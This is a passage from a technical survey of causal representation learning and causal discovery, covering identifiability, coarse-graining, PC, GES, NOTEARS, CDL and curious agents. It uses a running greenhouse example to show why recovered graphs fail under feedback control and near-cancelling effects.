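None of these methods recovers the variables exactly. They recover them "up to" some set of changes that the data can't detect. In a common case, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines, each output Z_j satisfies

```
Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))
```

where Z* are the true variables, π shuffles their order and ψ_j is any one-to-one function. A weaker guarantee applies the same formula to blocks, so that variables inside a block can stay mixed.

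| Data | Main assumptions | Recovered up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive images | Independent variables, any g | Not recoverable in general | Locatello and colleagues |
| Images with each variable held fixed in turn | g is a polynomial | Order, shift and scale | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Images under imperfect interventions | g is a polynomial, ranges partly independent | Blocks, mixed linearly | Ahuja and colleagues |
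| Image sequences with the agent's actions | On/off interactions in distinct patterns | Order and a one-to-one function of each variable | Lippe and colleagues |
| Image pairs from before and after | Each variable responds one-to-one to its noise | Order and a one-to-one function of each variable | Brehmer and colleagues |

These differences affect what a reader can learn from the graph. A shuffled order keeps the arrows but removes the variables' names. An unknown scale also removes the units, and it may be negative, so that the output for temperature falls as the air warms. With an arbitrary one-to-one function, a unit may stand for two degrees at one point on the scale and ten at another, so the effect per unit no longer has a clear meaning. Instead of "warm air dries the soil", the reader learns only that "variable 3 affects variable 1".

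Someone then has to name each learned variable. Lippe and colleagues suggest that a few samples labelled with what the agent actually acted on would be enough to match outputs to variables. That works if people have a word for what the output represents. But what a learner can recover depends on the interventions available, as *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) emphasises, and an agent's interventions needn't follow human vocabulary. If one lever always opens the valve and shuts the roof vent, the learner may recover soil moisture and air humidity as a single block that gardeners have no name for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes identifiability as a statement about what one can recover, rather than about which entities exist. A convincing name is also poor evidence that a variable is the right one,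 because features that people find easy to interpret inside a neural network may be neither unique nor identifiable, as the same paper points out.

Recent theory has mostly relaxed the conditions for recovery. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys results that include some for interventions that affect several unknown variables at once and work by Varici and colleagues (2025) on general nonlinear g. Most earlier theorems assume unlimited data, but *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples when g is linear. It also shows that the number of interventions needs to grow only logarithmically, even if nobody designed the interventions or knows their targets. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) adapts theorems from 2025 and covers latent variables that take separate values, such as "on" and "off". Its strictest condition is roughly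 that each latent variable has two measurements that depend on it alone, which is easier to meet with many measurements. Theorems like these can't determine what to call a variable, because a model with the labels swapped fits the data equally well.

### Predictors, representations and causal models

An agent may not need readable variables to do its job. The term "world model" tends to obscure this because, as Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, people use it for three different things. A predictor estimates what is likely to happen next. A representation turns raw observations into usable variables. A causal model specifies mechanisms, so that one can work out the effect of changing something. Dreamer, an agent that plans by predicting what will happen, learns compact internal states that predict well enough to control many tasks, but those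 states needn't correspond to anything a person could name. Even a good set of variables doesn't show which variables affect which others.

A predictor that takes actions as inputs may not be a model of interventions. Suppose the greenhouse log comes from a human operator who opened the valve whenever the leaves felt limp, and the camera can't detect limpness. An accurate predictor trained on this log could associate an open valve with poor growth. Kori and Russo give conditions under which such a prediction can be read as the effect of do(action). Either the agent must have chosen its actions at random, or the recorded state must include every common cause of action and outcome. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in every relevant state, and the recorded actions must be the same as the ones somebody would later impose.

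Kori and Russo also argue that one should ask what can be recovered of each part of a world model separately, then check that the parts fit together. Their example is a robot pushing a red block and a blue block towards a goal. Two models that store the blocks in opposite slots are equivalent if the swap also applies to the actions and the robot's goals. If it applies only to the state, the robot pushes the wrong block. A person who names the nodes of a recovered graph but takes the list of actions from somewhere else can create the same mismatch. Kori and Russo's framework is conceptual, and they leave algorithms and experiments to future work.

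### When a merged variable is still a cause

Even well-chosen variables may be too numerous to read. One remedy is to replace several of them with a macro-variable that summarises them. Air temperature, for example, already summarises the motion of about 10^22 molecules per litre. This summary works because heating the air affects the plants in much the same way whichever molecules speed up.

Total cholesterol did not work well as a causal variable. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain the conflict by noting that total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL is harmful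 and HDL is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease.

The same thing happens in the greenhouse if somebody merges temperature and moisture into a "climate score", C = T + M. There are several ways to raise C by 1:

| How C rises by 1 | Change in T | Change in M | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
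| Warm the air and let the soil dry | +2 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Warm the air and keep the soil as it was | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Water the soil | 0 | +1 | +0.6 |

So "the effect of C on growth" is undefined. A line fitted to the greenhouse record, with all variances 1 as before, has a slope of 0.51, which matches none of the three. More data would only make the estimate of that slope more precise.

Rubenstein and colleagues define when a coarse model does agree with a fine one. Let τ be the function that summarises the fine variables X, and let ω match each allowed intervention on the fine model to one on the coarse model, whose variables are Y. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine one if

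```
P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))   for every allowed intervention i
```

Intervening in the fine model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one fine counterpart, so that someone could carry it out. If one can add a second intervention to a first in the fine model, the same must hold in the coarse model. Without this last requirement, leaving the fine system alone could count as an intervention on the coarse one.

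C fails the test. Setting T = 1 and M = 0 gives an expected growth of 0.4, setting T = 0 and M = 1 gives 0.6, and the coarse model has only one prediction for do(C = 1). A different summary passes, namely S = 0.4T + 0.6M, for which the model becomes

```
S = 0.1H + 0.48V + noise
G = S + U_G
```

This is exact for interventions on the heater, the valve, growth, or temperature and moisture together. It can't represent fixing the temperature alone, because moisture, and therefore S, would still vary. The weights come from this crop's growth equation, so a grower who switched to cacti would need a new S. S could be called "growing conditions", but that name is much vaguer than "temperature".

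Averages are easier to name, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in one kind of linear model they are exact if every cause has the same total effect. Suppose the greenhouse has two valves and two beds. Opening the first valve by one notch adds 0.6 to the moisture of the first bed and 0.2 to that of the second, while opening the second valve by one notch adds 0.1 and 0.7. Each valve adds 0.8 in total, so raising the average valve setting by one notch raises average moisture by 0.8, whichever valve moves. If the second valve leaked and added only 0.4 in total, average moisture would rise by 0.8 or 0.4 depending on which valve moved. As with total cholesterol, the effect of changing the average would then depend on which part of it changed. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a model of where a linear process settles is an exact transformation of the model that follows the process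 through time, provided the noise stays constant over time and disturbances die out. This holds even if the settled model has feedback loops.

All these results depend on the list of allowed interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues stress that they may not hold for a longer list. The definition compares only probabilities, so two models can satisfy it and still disagree about counterfactuals. For example, the original greenhouse model and the version with sign-flipping moisture noise disagree about Tuesday. Rubenstein and colleagues leave counterfactuals to future work. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) notes that Beckers and Halpern criticised the definition in 2019, and proposes an alternative that needs no separate map between interventions. Related definitions are used to match a readable model to the activations of a neural network. For readability,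 approximate agreement would probably be more useful than exact agreement. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one, but they don't work out how much inaccuracy to accept.

### Making a graph smaller

One can also shrink a graph without inventing new quantities, on the assumption (which needs testing on people) that smaller diagrams help readers. Removing a variable loses nothing about the rest if it has no children, or if the graph has no loops and nobody will ever intervene on that variable. Rubenstein and colleagues prove both cases. If nobody waters the greenhouse by hand, moisture can go, and substituting its equation into the one for growth gives

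```
G = 0.48V + 0.1T + noise
```

Every effect of the heater, the valve and the temperature is still correct. The new equation is arguably more helpful than the old one, because the coefficient for temperature is now its whole effect. Removing temperature instead is also exact but makes the graph harder to read. Moisture and growth then share the noise from the weather, so they need a double-headed arrow between them, and the graph gains an arrow straight from the heater to growth.

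Cluster DAGs, a construction by Anand and colleagues, keep all the variables but draw groups of them as single nodes. One group has an arrow to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. Grouping temperature with moisture gives three arrows, from the heater to the group, from the valve to the group and from the group to growth. The missing arrows still correctly indicate that the heater and the valve affect growth only through the group. The group remains a pair of numbers, so fixing it means fixing both, which avoids the trouble with C. However, the reader can no longer see what happens inside the group, such as warm air drying the soil. Some groupings are also impossible. For example, putting the heater with soil moisture would create a loop, because the heater affects temperature and temperature affects moisture.

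Choosing the groups by hand becomes impractical in a large graph. *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (2025) presents an algorithm that looks for the summary that keeps the most independence statements from the original graph within a given limit on the number of nodes. If the greenhouse graph may have only four nodes, for example, grouping temperature with moisture hides that the valve doesn't affect the temperature. Grouping the heater with temperature preserves that information, but hides whether the heater acts on the plants directly. People can use the resulting summaries for causal inference as they stand. SSumM, a leading general-purpose method for summarising graphs, produced cycles and self-loops when applied to a causal DAG, so its output was no longer a DAG.

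Merging nodes tends to weaken a graph's assumptions, since the merged graph allows influences that the original ruled out. *Causal DAG Summarization* counts this as an advantage when the original graph wrongly lacks an arrow, because the summary may restore the connection. Deleting a weak arrow instead adds a false assumption that there is no direct influence. In the greenhouse, the arrow from temperature to growth has the smallest coefficient, 0.4. If we delete it and leave the other coefficients unchanged, the model predicts that turning up the heater by one notch lowers growth by 0.3, when it actually raises growth by 0.1. Calculating such errors before deleting anything requires the equations, not just a drawing. Whether an arrow counts as weak also depends on the units, and a variable that a learner has recovered only up to scale has no units.

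## Recovering a graph from what an agent does and sees

Causal discovery means finding the arrows between variables that somebody has already chosen. Five variables allow 29,281 DAGs and ten allow about 4 × 10^18, so checking every graph soon becomes impractical. In the greenhouse example, an agent sets the heater and the valve independently and at random, and a log records H, V, T, M and G once a day. A discovery algorithm receives the log but not the equations.

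### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if the data show that some set of the other variables makes the pair independent. One such set is enough because, according to *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), an arrow joins two variables exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. This holds if the Markov condition and faithfulness are satisfied and there are no hidden confounders.

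The greenhouse graph starts with ten lines. PC first tests each pair of variables without conditioning on anything, then conditions on one variable at a time, then on two.

| Variables conditioned on | Independences found | Lines left |
|---|---|---|
| None | H and V; T and V | 8 |
| One | H and M given T; H and G given T | 6 |
| Two | V and G given M and T | 5 |

It stops there because no remaining pair has enough neighbours for a larger test. The surviving lines are H–T, T–M, V–M, T–G and M–G.

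PC gets the directions from the tests it has already done. It separated V and T without conditioning on M, so both arrows point into M. It had to condition on M to separate V from G, so the arrow between M and G points to G. The arrow between T and G must then also point to G, to avoid a loop. The result is the equivalence class described earlier, in which the line between H and T has no direction. One experiment on the heater would determine that direction. The agent's random settings already amount to one, so the algorithm only needs that information as input.

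PC runs fewer tests by conditioning only on a variable's current neighbours. This is safe because, if no arrow joins two variables, the parents of one of them will separate the pair. Testing every possible set would take up to 8 tests per pair in the greenhouse and about 3 × 10^14 with fifty variables. Glymour and colleagues consider PC feasible for tens of thousands of variables if each has few neighbours. Testing each pair only once, conditioning on all the other variables, would draw a false line between the valve and the temperature, because conditioning on moisture makes them dependent.

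In a real log, somebody has to decide when a correlation is close enough to zero. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use partial correlations, which measure the correlation left over once other variables are accounted for. In the greenhouse, for example, the heater and moisture have a correlation of −0.34. That is the product of the correlation between heater and temperature (0.71) and the one between temperature and moisture (−0.48), so nothing is left over given T. With n rows of data and k variables conditioned on, PC keeps a line if the estimated partial correlation r satisfies

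```
√(n − k − 3) · ½ · |ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))| > 1.96
```

where 1.96 is the usual cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate. The correlation between temperature and growth is only 0.11, because the two effects of warmth nearly cancel, so with 100 days of data PC would wrongly delete that line about four times in five.

One wrong deletion changes which tests PC does next and which arrows it can orient. PC may also infer both directions for the same line. The implementation in *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) keeps one direction and discards the other, so the result depends on the order of the tests. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) describes versions that don't depend on the order. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that, for normally distributed data and sparse graphs, PC finds the right lines as the log grows, even with many more variables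 than rows. But Glymour and colleagues point out that, in general, methods of this kind give no error probabilities for a log of a given length and no confidence intervals for the graph, so a reader can't tell from the drawing which arrows are doubtful.

### Scoring whole graphs

Other algorithms score each graph by how well it fits the data and look for the best score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

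```
score = log-likelihood − (k/2) · ln n
```

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of rows. Adding an arrow never worsens the fit, even if the arrow is false, so the penalty is meant to keep out arrows that only fit noise. With 1,000 days of data, an arrow has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worth adding.

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), by David Chickering, moves between equivalence classes rather than single graphs. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the arrow that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it deletes arrows by the same rule. On a long greenhouse log, it would add H–T, V–M, T–M, M–G, V–G and T–G, in that order.

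The line V–G is a mistake. When GES joins moisture to growth, it draws the arrow from growth to moisture because that improves the fit more than the correct arrow would. This leaves the correlation between valve and growth unexplained, so GES joins those two as well. In the resulting graph of six arrows, the arrow between moisture and growth can point either way without changing the fit. When it points to growth, the line V–G does not improve the fit, so GES deletes it in the second phase and ends with the same equivalence class as PC.

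GES makes much the same assumptions as PC, and also assumes that the family of distributions chosen for the score is correct. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) notes that GES is guaranteed to reach the best-scoring class given unlimited data and certain assumptions, but not with a finite sample.

Their own method, NOTEARS, changes all the coefficients at once instead of adding or deleting one arrow at a time. It puts them in a matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of variable i in the equation for variable j. It then solves

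```
minimise    (1/2n) · ‖X − XW‖² + λ · ‖W‖₁
subject to  h(W) = trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0
```

X is the log and d is the number of variables. The first term measures how badly the equations predict the log, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero.

The condition h(W) = 0 rules out loops. W∘W squares every coefficient, so positive and negative loops can't cancel. The diagonal of the k-th power of that matrix adds up the products of the squared coefficients along every route of k arrows that returns to its start. The matrix exponential adds these sums for all route lengths, giving longer routes less weight, and subtracting d makes the result zero when there are no loops. For the original greenhouse, h is 0. If the valve also responded to moisture with a coefficient of −0.5, h would be 0.16, and with −0.25 it would be 0.04. Because h falls smoothly as a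 loop weakens, standard numerical software can follow its slope towards a graph without loops. Zheng and colleagues implemented the whole method in about 50 lines of Python.

NOTEARS may stop at a graph that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. On random graphs with ten variables, Zheng and colleagues found that many of its solutions were very close to the exact optimum.

The version they tested assumes linear equations. It doesn't need faithfulness, but its least-squares score depends on the units. With every noise variance at 1, drawing H → T leaves an unexplained variance of 1 in the heater and 1 in the temperature, a total of 2, while T → H leaves 0.5 and 2, a total of 2.5. Least squares therefore picks the true direction, which PC and GES couldn't determine. But if somebody records temperature in units twice as large, the totals become 1.25 for the true direction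 and 1 for the reverse, so least squares picks the reverse. In effect, the score assumes that the noise terms have equal variances in whatever units the log uses. *A hybrid constrained continuous optimization approach for optimal causal discovery from biological data* tests later methods of this kind, including DECI, which allows nonlinear equations and noise that isn't normally distributed.

It's hard to say which of these algorithms is best. In Kalisch and Bühlmann's simulations, 91% of the lines that PC found were correct. The share was much lower for GES, which found many of the true lines but also many false ones. Zheng and colleagues found PC so much less accurate than a fast version of GES that they left its results out. In their simulations, the fast GES was competitive with NOTEARS on graphs with about two arrows per variable, and much worse on graphs with about four. The two groups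 simulated different graphs and measured accuracy differently, so both could be right.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have agreed on a graph with 20 arrows. They counted how many arrows must be added, deleted or reversed to turn each learned graph into the agreed one. NOTEARS and the fast version of GES each needed 22 changes. By that measure, both did slightly worse than a graph with no arrows, which would need 20.

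### Using the shape of the noise

The noise can sometimes reveal the direction of a line that independence tests leave plain. An additive noise model assumes that

```
Y = f(X) + E,   with E independent of X
```

For many kinds of function and noise, the noise can be independent of the cause in only one direction. Suppose a heater has two equally likely settings, H = 1 and H = −1, and the temperature T is H plus the effect of the weather, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The noise in the temperature is then ±1 at either heater setting. In the reverse model, where temperature sets the heater, the best straight line is H = 0.5T. This line predicts H exactly when T is 2 or −2, but misses by 1 either way when T is 0. The size of the error depends on T, so the reverse model fails and the arrow must run from heater to temperature.

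If H and the noise were both normally distributed, the errors would be independent of the supposed cause in both directions, so the method couldn't determine which direction was correct. Glymour and colleagues trace the linear version, which requires non-normal noise, to Shimizu and colleagues, and the nonlinear versions to Hoyer and colleagues and to Zhang and Hyvärinen. All of these methods determine the extra arrow directions by restricting how the noise can enter. If stronger heating also made the temperature more erratic, the simple additive model would fail in the true direction as well.

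### Actions as experiments

An agent can also learn which way an arrow points by acting. Randomising a variable cuts the arrows into it, so two graphs that imply the same independences in an ordinary log may imply different ones during an experiment. For example, randomising the heater cuts the arrow in T → H but not the one in H → T, so heater and temperature become independent only under the first graph. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, show that the data determine the whole graph if, for every arrow, some experiment sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow joins.

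Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to recover a causal graph. If each experiment randomises one variable, N variables need at most N − 1 experiments. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, rounded down. In the worst case, where an arrow joins every pair of variables, no strategy can succeed with fewer experiments than these limits. For a thousand variables, the limits are 999 and 10 experiments.

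The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. Three experiments are enough for the five greenhouse variables, if somebody could set them all:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | H, T, G |
| 2 | V, T |
| 3 | M, G |

For every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two, which shows whether that variable affects the other. A second experiment randomises either only the other variable or neither. For H and T, for example, experiment 2 randomises T but not H, and H is unaffected, so there is either an arrow from H to T or no arrow. Experiment 3 randomises neither, and the two stay correlated whatever one conditions on, so there must be an arrow from H to T. Experiment 1 randomises both, so it provides no information about this pair.

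Limiting how many variables each experiment can randomise raises the number of experiments needed. For sixteen variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formulas give 5 different experiments with no limit, 7 with a limit of four variables per experiment, and 15 with a limit of one. The formulas assume that each experiment provides enough data to determine every independence and that there are no hidden confounders or feedback. If hidden confounders are possible, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments, each randomising one variable, are still enough for N variables.

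The greenhouse agent couldn't carry out the three experiments in the table because it has no direct control over temperature, moisture or growth. It needed the independences in its log to orient the arrows among these variables. While the agent sets the valve at random, it also can't learn from its log what the valve would normally respond to.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent with little time should start with the experiment it will probably learn the most from. According to Eberhardt and colleagues, Kevin Murphy and, independently, Simon Tong and Daphne Koller asked in 2001 how to choose that experiment. The agent starts with a probability for each possible graph and calculates how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, in bits.

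If the log contains only the heater, temperature and moisture, PC returns the undirected chain H–T–M, which represents three possible graphs: H → T → M, H ← T → M and H ← T ← M. If they are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Randomising the temperature would distinguish all three and remove the full 1.58 bits of uncertainty, because only moisture would respond in the first graph, both the heater and moisture in the second, and only the heater in the third.

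Randomising the heater is less informative. There is a one in three chance that temperature and moisture respond, which leaves only H → T → M. Otherwise neither responds and two graphs remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average reduction in entropy is 1.58 − 2/3 = 0.92 bits. The agent should still do this experiment because it can set the heater but not the temperature. In this greenhouse, both variables would respond, which would identify the graph. With noisy data and more variables, the agent has to average over possible results as well as graphs, so exact calculation quickly requires too much computation.

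### Letting time orient the arrows

Most agents record the order of events, which a daily log of settings and outcomes leaves out. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually treats experience as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and reaches a new state. If every effect takes at least one step, all arrows run from the current state and action to the next state, so their directions are already known.

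Causal dynamics learning, or CDL, a method that Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) presented in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, does one test per possible arrow. To decide whether current variable i affects next-step variable j, it compares two predictions of j, one from the action and the whole current state, the other from the same information without i:

```
CMI = average of log [ p(next j | action, state) / p(next j | action, state without i) ]
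```

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero if i adds nothing to the prediction. CDL draws an arrow from i to j if the quantity exceeds a chosen threshold. The method hides the action instead of i to test whether the action affects j.

Conditioning on everything else works here because everything conditioned on comes before the outcome. In an ordinary log, it would draw false lines, as it did for the valve and the temperature. Here, any indirect route from i to next-step j either arrives through another current variable or the action, where conditioning blocks it, or passes through a later collider, which blocks the route because it is not conditioned on. The proof requires the Markov condition, faithfulness, a recorded state that contains everything relevant, and next-step variables that are independent of one another given the current state and action.

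Whether these assumptions hold depends on the length of a step. In the greenhouse, water reaches the plants through the soil within the same day. If one step is a day, the valve setting helps to predict the day's growth even when the agent knows the previous day's state, so CDL would draw an arrow from the valve straight to growth. The arrows would point the right way, but the graph would not show that the water works through the soil. Hourly steps might let CDL recover the path through the soil.

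Redundant variables cause a different problem. Suppose the state includes temperature, moisture and the climate score C = T + M. Hiding any one of them doesn't make the prediction worse, because the other two determine it, so CDL would find that none of the three affects growth. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the state contain no redundant information. Their example of redundancy is a state that records both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand. This could be a problem for the kind of world model that Kori and Russo propose, in which the graph also has nodes for relations, such as one block leaning on another. If the model computes a relation entirely from the states of the two blocks, and the test also includes those states, the relation can't improve the prediction.

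Wang and colleagues reward the agent for finding transitions that its current graph can't explain. The reward is high when a network that uses all the variables predicts the next state better than one restricted to the arrows found so far, which suggests that an arrow is missing. Rewarding the agent for any large prediction error worked slightly worse, because the agent kept repeating transitions that were random.

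CDL was tested in two simulators. The first has ten coloured objects, and changing an object's colour changes the colours of its descendants in a known graph. CDL correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible arrows there as present or absent. The second has a robot arm, three cubes and three randomly moving markers. CDL classified 90.2% of the possible arrows correctly, compared with 84.4% for a method that instead penalises the number of inputs. That graph has 552 possible arrows, so 90.2% means about 54 errors. Correctly omitted arrows count towards the percentage, so a nearly empty graph could score well if the true graph has few arrows.

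The learned arrows helped with prediction. Wang and colleagues moved irrelevant objects or markers to positions the agent had never encountered. CDL predicted the other variables about as well as before, while the accuracy of models that use every variable fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments.

The graph also shows which variables one can leave out. CDL keeps the variables that the agent can affect and any that influence those. In a greenhouse with a clock on the wall, it would keep the outdoor temperature, which the agent can't change but affects the air inside, and drop the clock. This also gives a reader a smaller graph, but it would leave out the clock even if the reader wanted to know about it.

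### A curious agent for arrows that switch

CDL learns one graph for all situations, so it can't record that the valve stops affecting the soil when the irrigation tank is empty. Zhao and colleagues built an agent that learns several graphs and the contexts in which each applies. Their example is a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked.

The agent's neural network turns each state into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of several learned prototypes, each of which stands for a context. A second network gives the probability of every possible arrow in that context, and the agent uses the resulting graph to predict the next state. A penalty on the number of arrows helps keep different contexts apart. If the agent grouped days when the tank is full with days when it is empty, it would need the arrow from the valve to the soil on all of them. Separating the contexts lets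 it drop the arrow on days when the tank is empty. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that the contexts can be recovered up to a change of labels, assuming that pooling data from several graphs yields every arrow that appears in any of them.

To choose where to experiment, the agent adds up the entropies of all the arrow probabilities in its current context and treats the sum as a reward. An arrow with a probability of one half adds the most, and one that is almost certainly present or absent adds very little. The agent then sets a variable, checks whether the other variables' next values become more or less likely than its model had predicted, and adjusts the arrow probabilities. Unlike the calculation with the three chains, this reward measures how uncertain the arrows are now rather than how much an experiment would reduce that uncertainty. The agent might therefore keep seeking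 out arrows that no available experiment can settle.

Zhao and colleagues used a version of the coloured objects in which the colour of the first object determines which of two graphs applies. They corrupted the values of two, four or six objects with noise and measured how well each method predicted the colours, averaging over eight runs. FCDL also learns graphs that depend on context, but lacks the curiosity reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread across runs, for two pairs of graphs.

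| Graphs and number of noisy objects | Curious agent | FCDL | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or fork, 2 | 63.2 ± 13.9 | 57.8 ± 9.9 | 35.6 ± 1.9 |
| Full or fork, 6 | 50.0 ± 8.6 | 47.7 ± 6.7 | 42.2 ± 1.4 |
| Full or chain, 2 | 52.0 ± 6.6 | 50.7 ± 10.1 | 34.9 ± 1.6 |
| Full or chain, 6 | 49.7 ± 5.1 | 48.1 ± 5.9 | 42.1 ± 1.3 |

Learning more than one graph clearly helped, since both context-dependent methods beat CDL. The evidence that curiosity helped is weaker, because the curious agent's lead over FCDL is smaller than the spread across runs in every row. In a separate task, a robot arm handled a ball near a box that attracted it only when both the ball and the box were red. The curious agent earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 2.77 for FCDL and 1.10 for CDL. Zhao and colleagues also removed two parts of their method in turn, and each removal lowered prediction accuracy in five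 of six settings.

Prediction accuracy and reward are indirect evidence about the learned graphs, which Zhao and colleagues show as pictures beside the true ones. Allowing the agent too few contexts made performance much worse, because it had to merge different graphs. Allowing four contexts when only two existed did little harm to prediction, but the agent learned four graphs, some of them near-duplicates. Someone would have to recognise and merge these before showing the graphs to a reader.

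The agent can learn only about contexts it can reach. Zhao and colleagues show how to calculate which states are reachable by alternating the allowed interventions with the system's own changes. If the greenhouse tank never runs dry during the experiments and the agent cannot empty it, the agent will not learn the graph for an empty tank.

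## Why recovered graphs are often wrong

The greenhouse log was unusually easy to learn from because the agent set the heater and the valve at random, the log contained every relevant variable, and no effects cancelled exactly. When an agent is doing a real job, at least one of these conditions will often fail. A discovery algorithm may then return a wrong graph that looks just as convincing as a correct one.

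### A competent agent hides causes

Suppose the agent uses the valve to keep the soil moisture steady. One unit of warmth dries the soil by 0.5 and one notch on the valve wets it by 0.8, so the agent sets V = 0.625T. The equation for moisture becomes

```
M = 0.8 × 0.625T − 0.5T + U_M = U_M
```

Moisture is now uncorrelated with both of its causes. The valve setting is also now proportional to the temperature, with V = 0.625T, so the log fits M = c(V − 0.625T) + U_M equally well for every c, including zero. It also fits G = 0.6M + 0.64V + U_G as well as the true equation for growth. A grower who read that equation would conclude that opening the valve helps the plants without wetting the soil.

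Some randomness in the agent's actions makes the two variables distinguishable again. If the agent adds a random adjustment with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each valve setting, an ordinary regression of moisture on V and T recovers 0.8 and −0.5. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point about heating a house in a blog post, *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). As long as the owner's control is slightly imperfect, a regression on the outdoor temperature and the heating setting finds both effects. But the adjustments make the agent worse at its job by raising the variance of soil moisture from 1 to 1.16. Going back to purely random settings would raise it to 2.14.

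Even with these adjustments, the PC algorithm returns the wrong graph, no matter how long the log is. Temperature and moisture remain uncorrelated because the adjustments are unrelated to temperature, so PC deletes the edge between them. It separated the two without conditioning on the valve, so it treats the valve as a collider and points both remaining arrows into it. In the resulting graph, soil moisture affects the valve and the valve affects nothing. Adding the constraint that the agent sets the valve before the soil responds would fix the direction of that arrow, but the arrow from temperature to moisture would still be missing.

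The agent needed to know both coefficients to cancel the effect of temperature exactly. With V = 0.6T plus the same adjustments, temperature and moisture would have a correlation of −0.026, which PC could eventually detect. (A daily log would need about fifteen years to give it an even chance.) Controllers that use feedback don't need such precise knowledge. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated one that follows

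```
rate of change of O = k(R − P),   P = O + D
```

O is the controller's output, P the quantity it controls, R the target and D an outside disturbance. The controller never measures D. It only keeps adjusting O until P is back on target. With R fixed at zero, the correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
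| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in this simulation, so the only detectable correlation is between the two variables with no direct link. The output O and the controlled quantity P are uncorrelated because P is proportional to O's rate of change, and a bounded quantity is uncorrelated in the long run with its own rate of change. This doesn't depend on k having a particular value. A controller's purpose is to cancel disturbances, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that randomly drawn coefficients almost never cancel, doesn't apply here.

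Kennaway concludes that methods that rely on faithfulness cannot be applied to such systems, but experiments can. If somebody pours water on the soil and the moisture soon returns to its old level, that is evidence of a controller. Frequent measurements can also help, because some may be taken while the system is still correcting a disturbance. In one of his examples, measurements of a capacitor's voltage and current show no trace of the relationship between the two if the measurements are too far apart in time.

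### Effects that nearly cancel

Effects can also cancel when nobody is controlling anything, as in the earlier example where warmth directly raises growth by 0.3 instead of 0.4. This one cancellation would cause PC to make three errors, even with unlimited data. First, it would find temperature and growth uncorrelated and delete the line between them. It would then keep a false line between valve and growth, because separating those two requires conditioning on temperature, which is no longer a neighbour of either. Finally, it would point the arrow between moisture and growth the wrong way, so that growth appears to affect soil moisture.

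An exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near one causes the same problem in a log of realistic length. With a direct effect of 0.31, the correlation between temperature and growth is 0.011. Even with 84 years of daily records, the usual test would miss this correlation about half the time.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common such cancellations are. If each coefficient is an axis of a space, the models in which a given pair of effects cancels exactly form a surface with no volume. The models in which they nearly cancel form a slab around that surface, which does have volume. There are many such surfaces, because the effects linking each pair of variables can cancel under each choice of other variables to condition on. Ten variables give 11,520 combinations of a pair and a conditioning set.

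The models were random ten-variable graphs in which each variable had two neighbours on average, with coefficients drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The table gives the share of models in which at least one real dependence was weaker than a threshold. The number of rows comes from the test that PC uses.

| Threshold for the correlation | Rows for an even chance of detecting it | Share of models with a weaker dependence |
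|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 400 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 38,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 3.8 million | About 70% |

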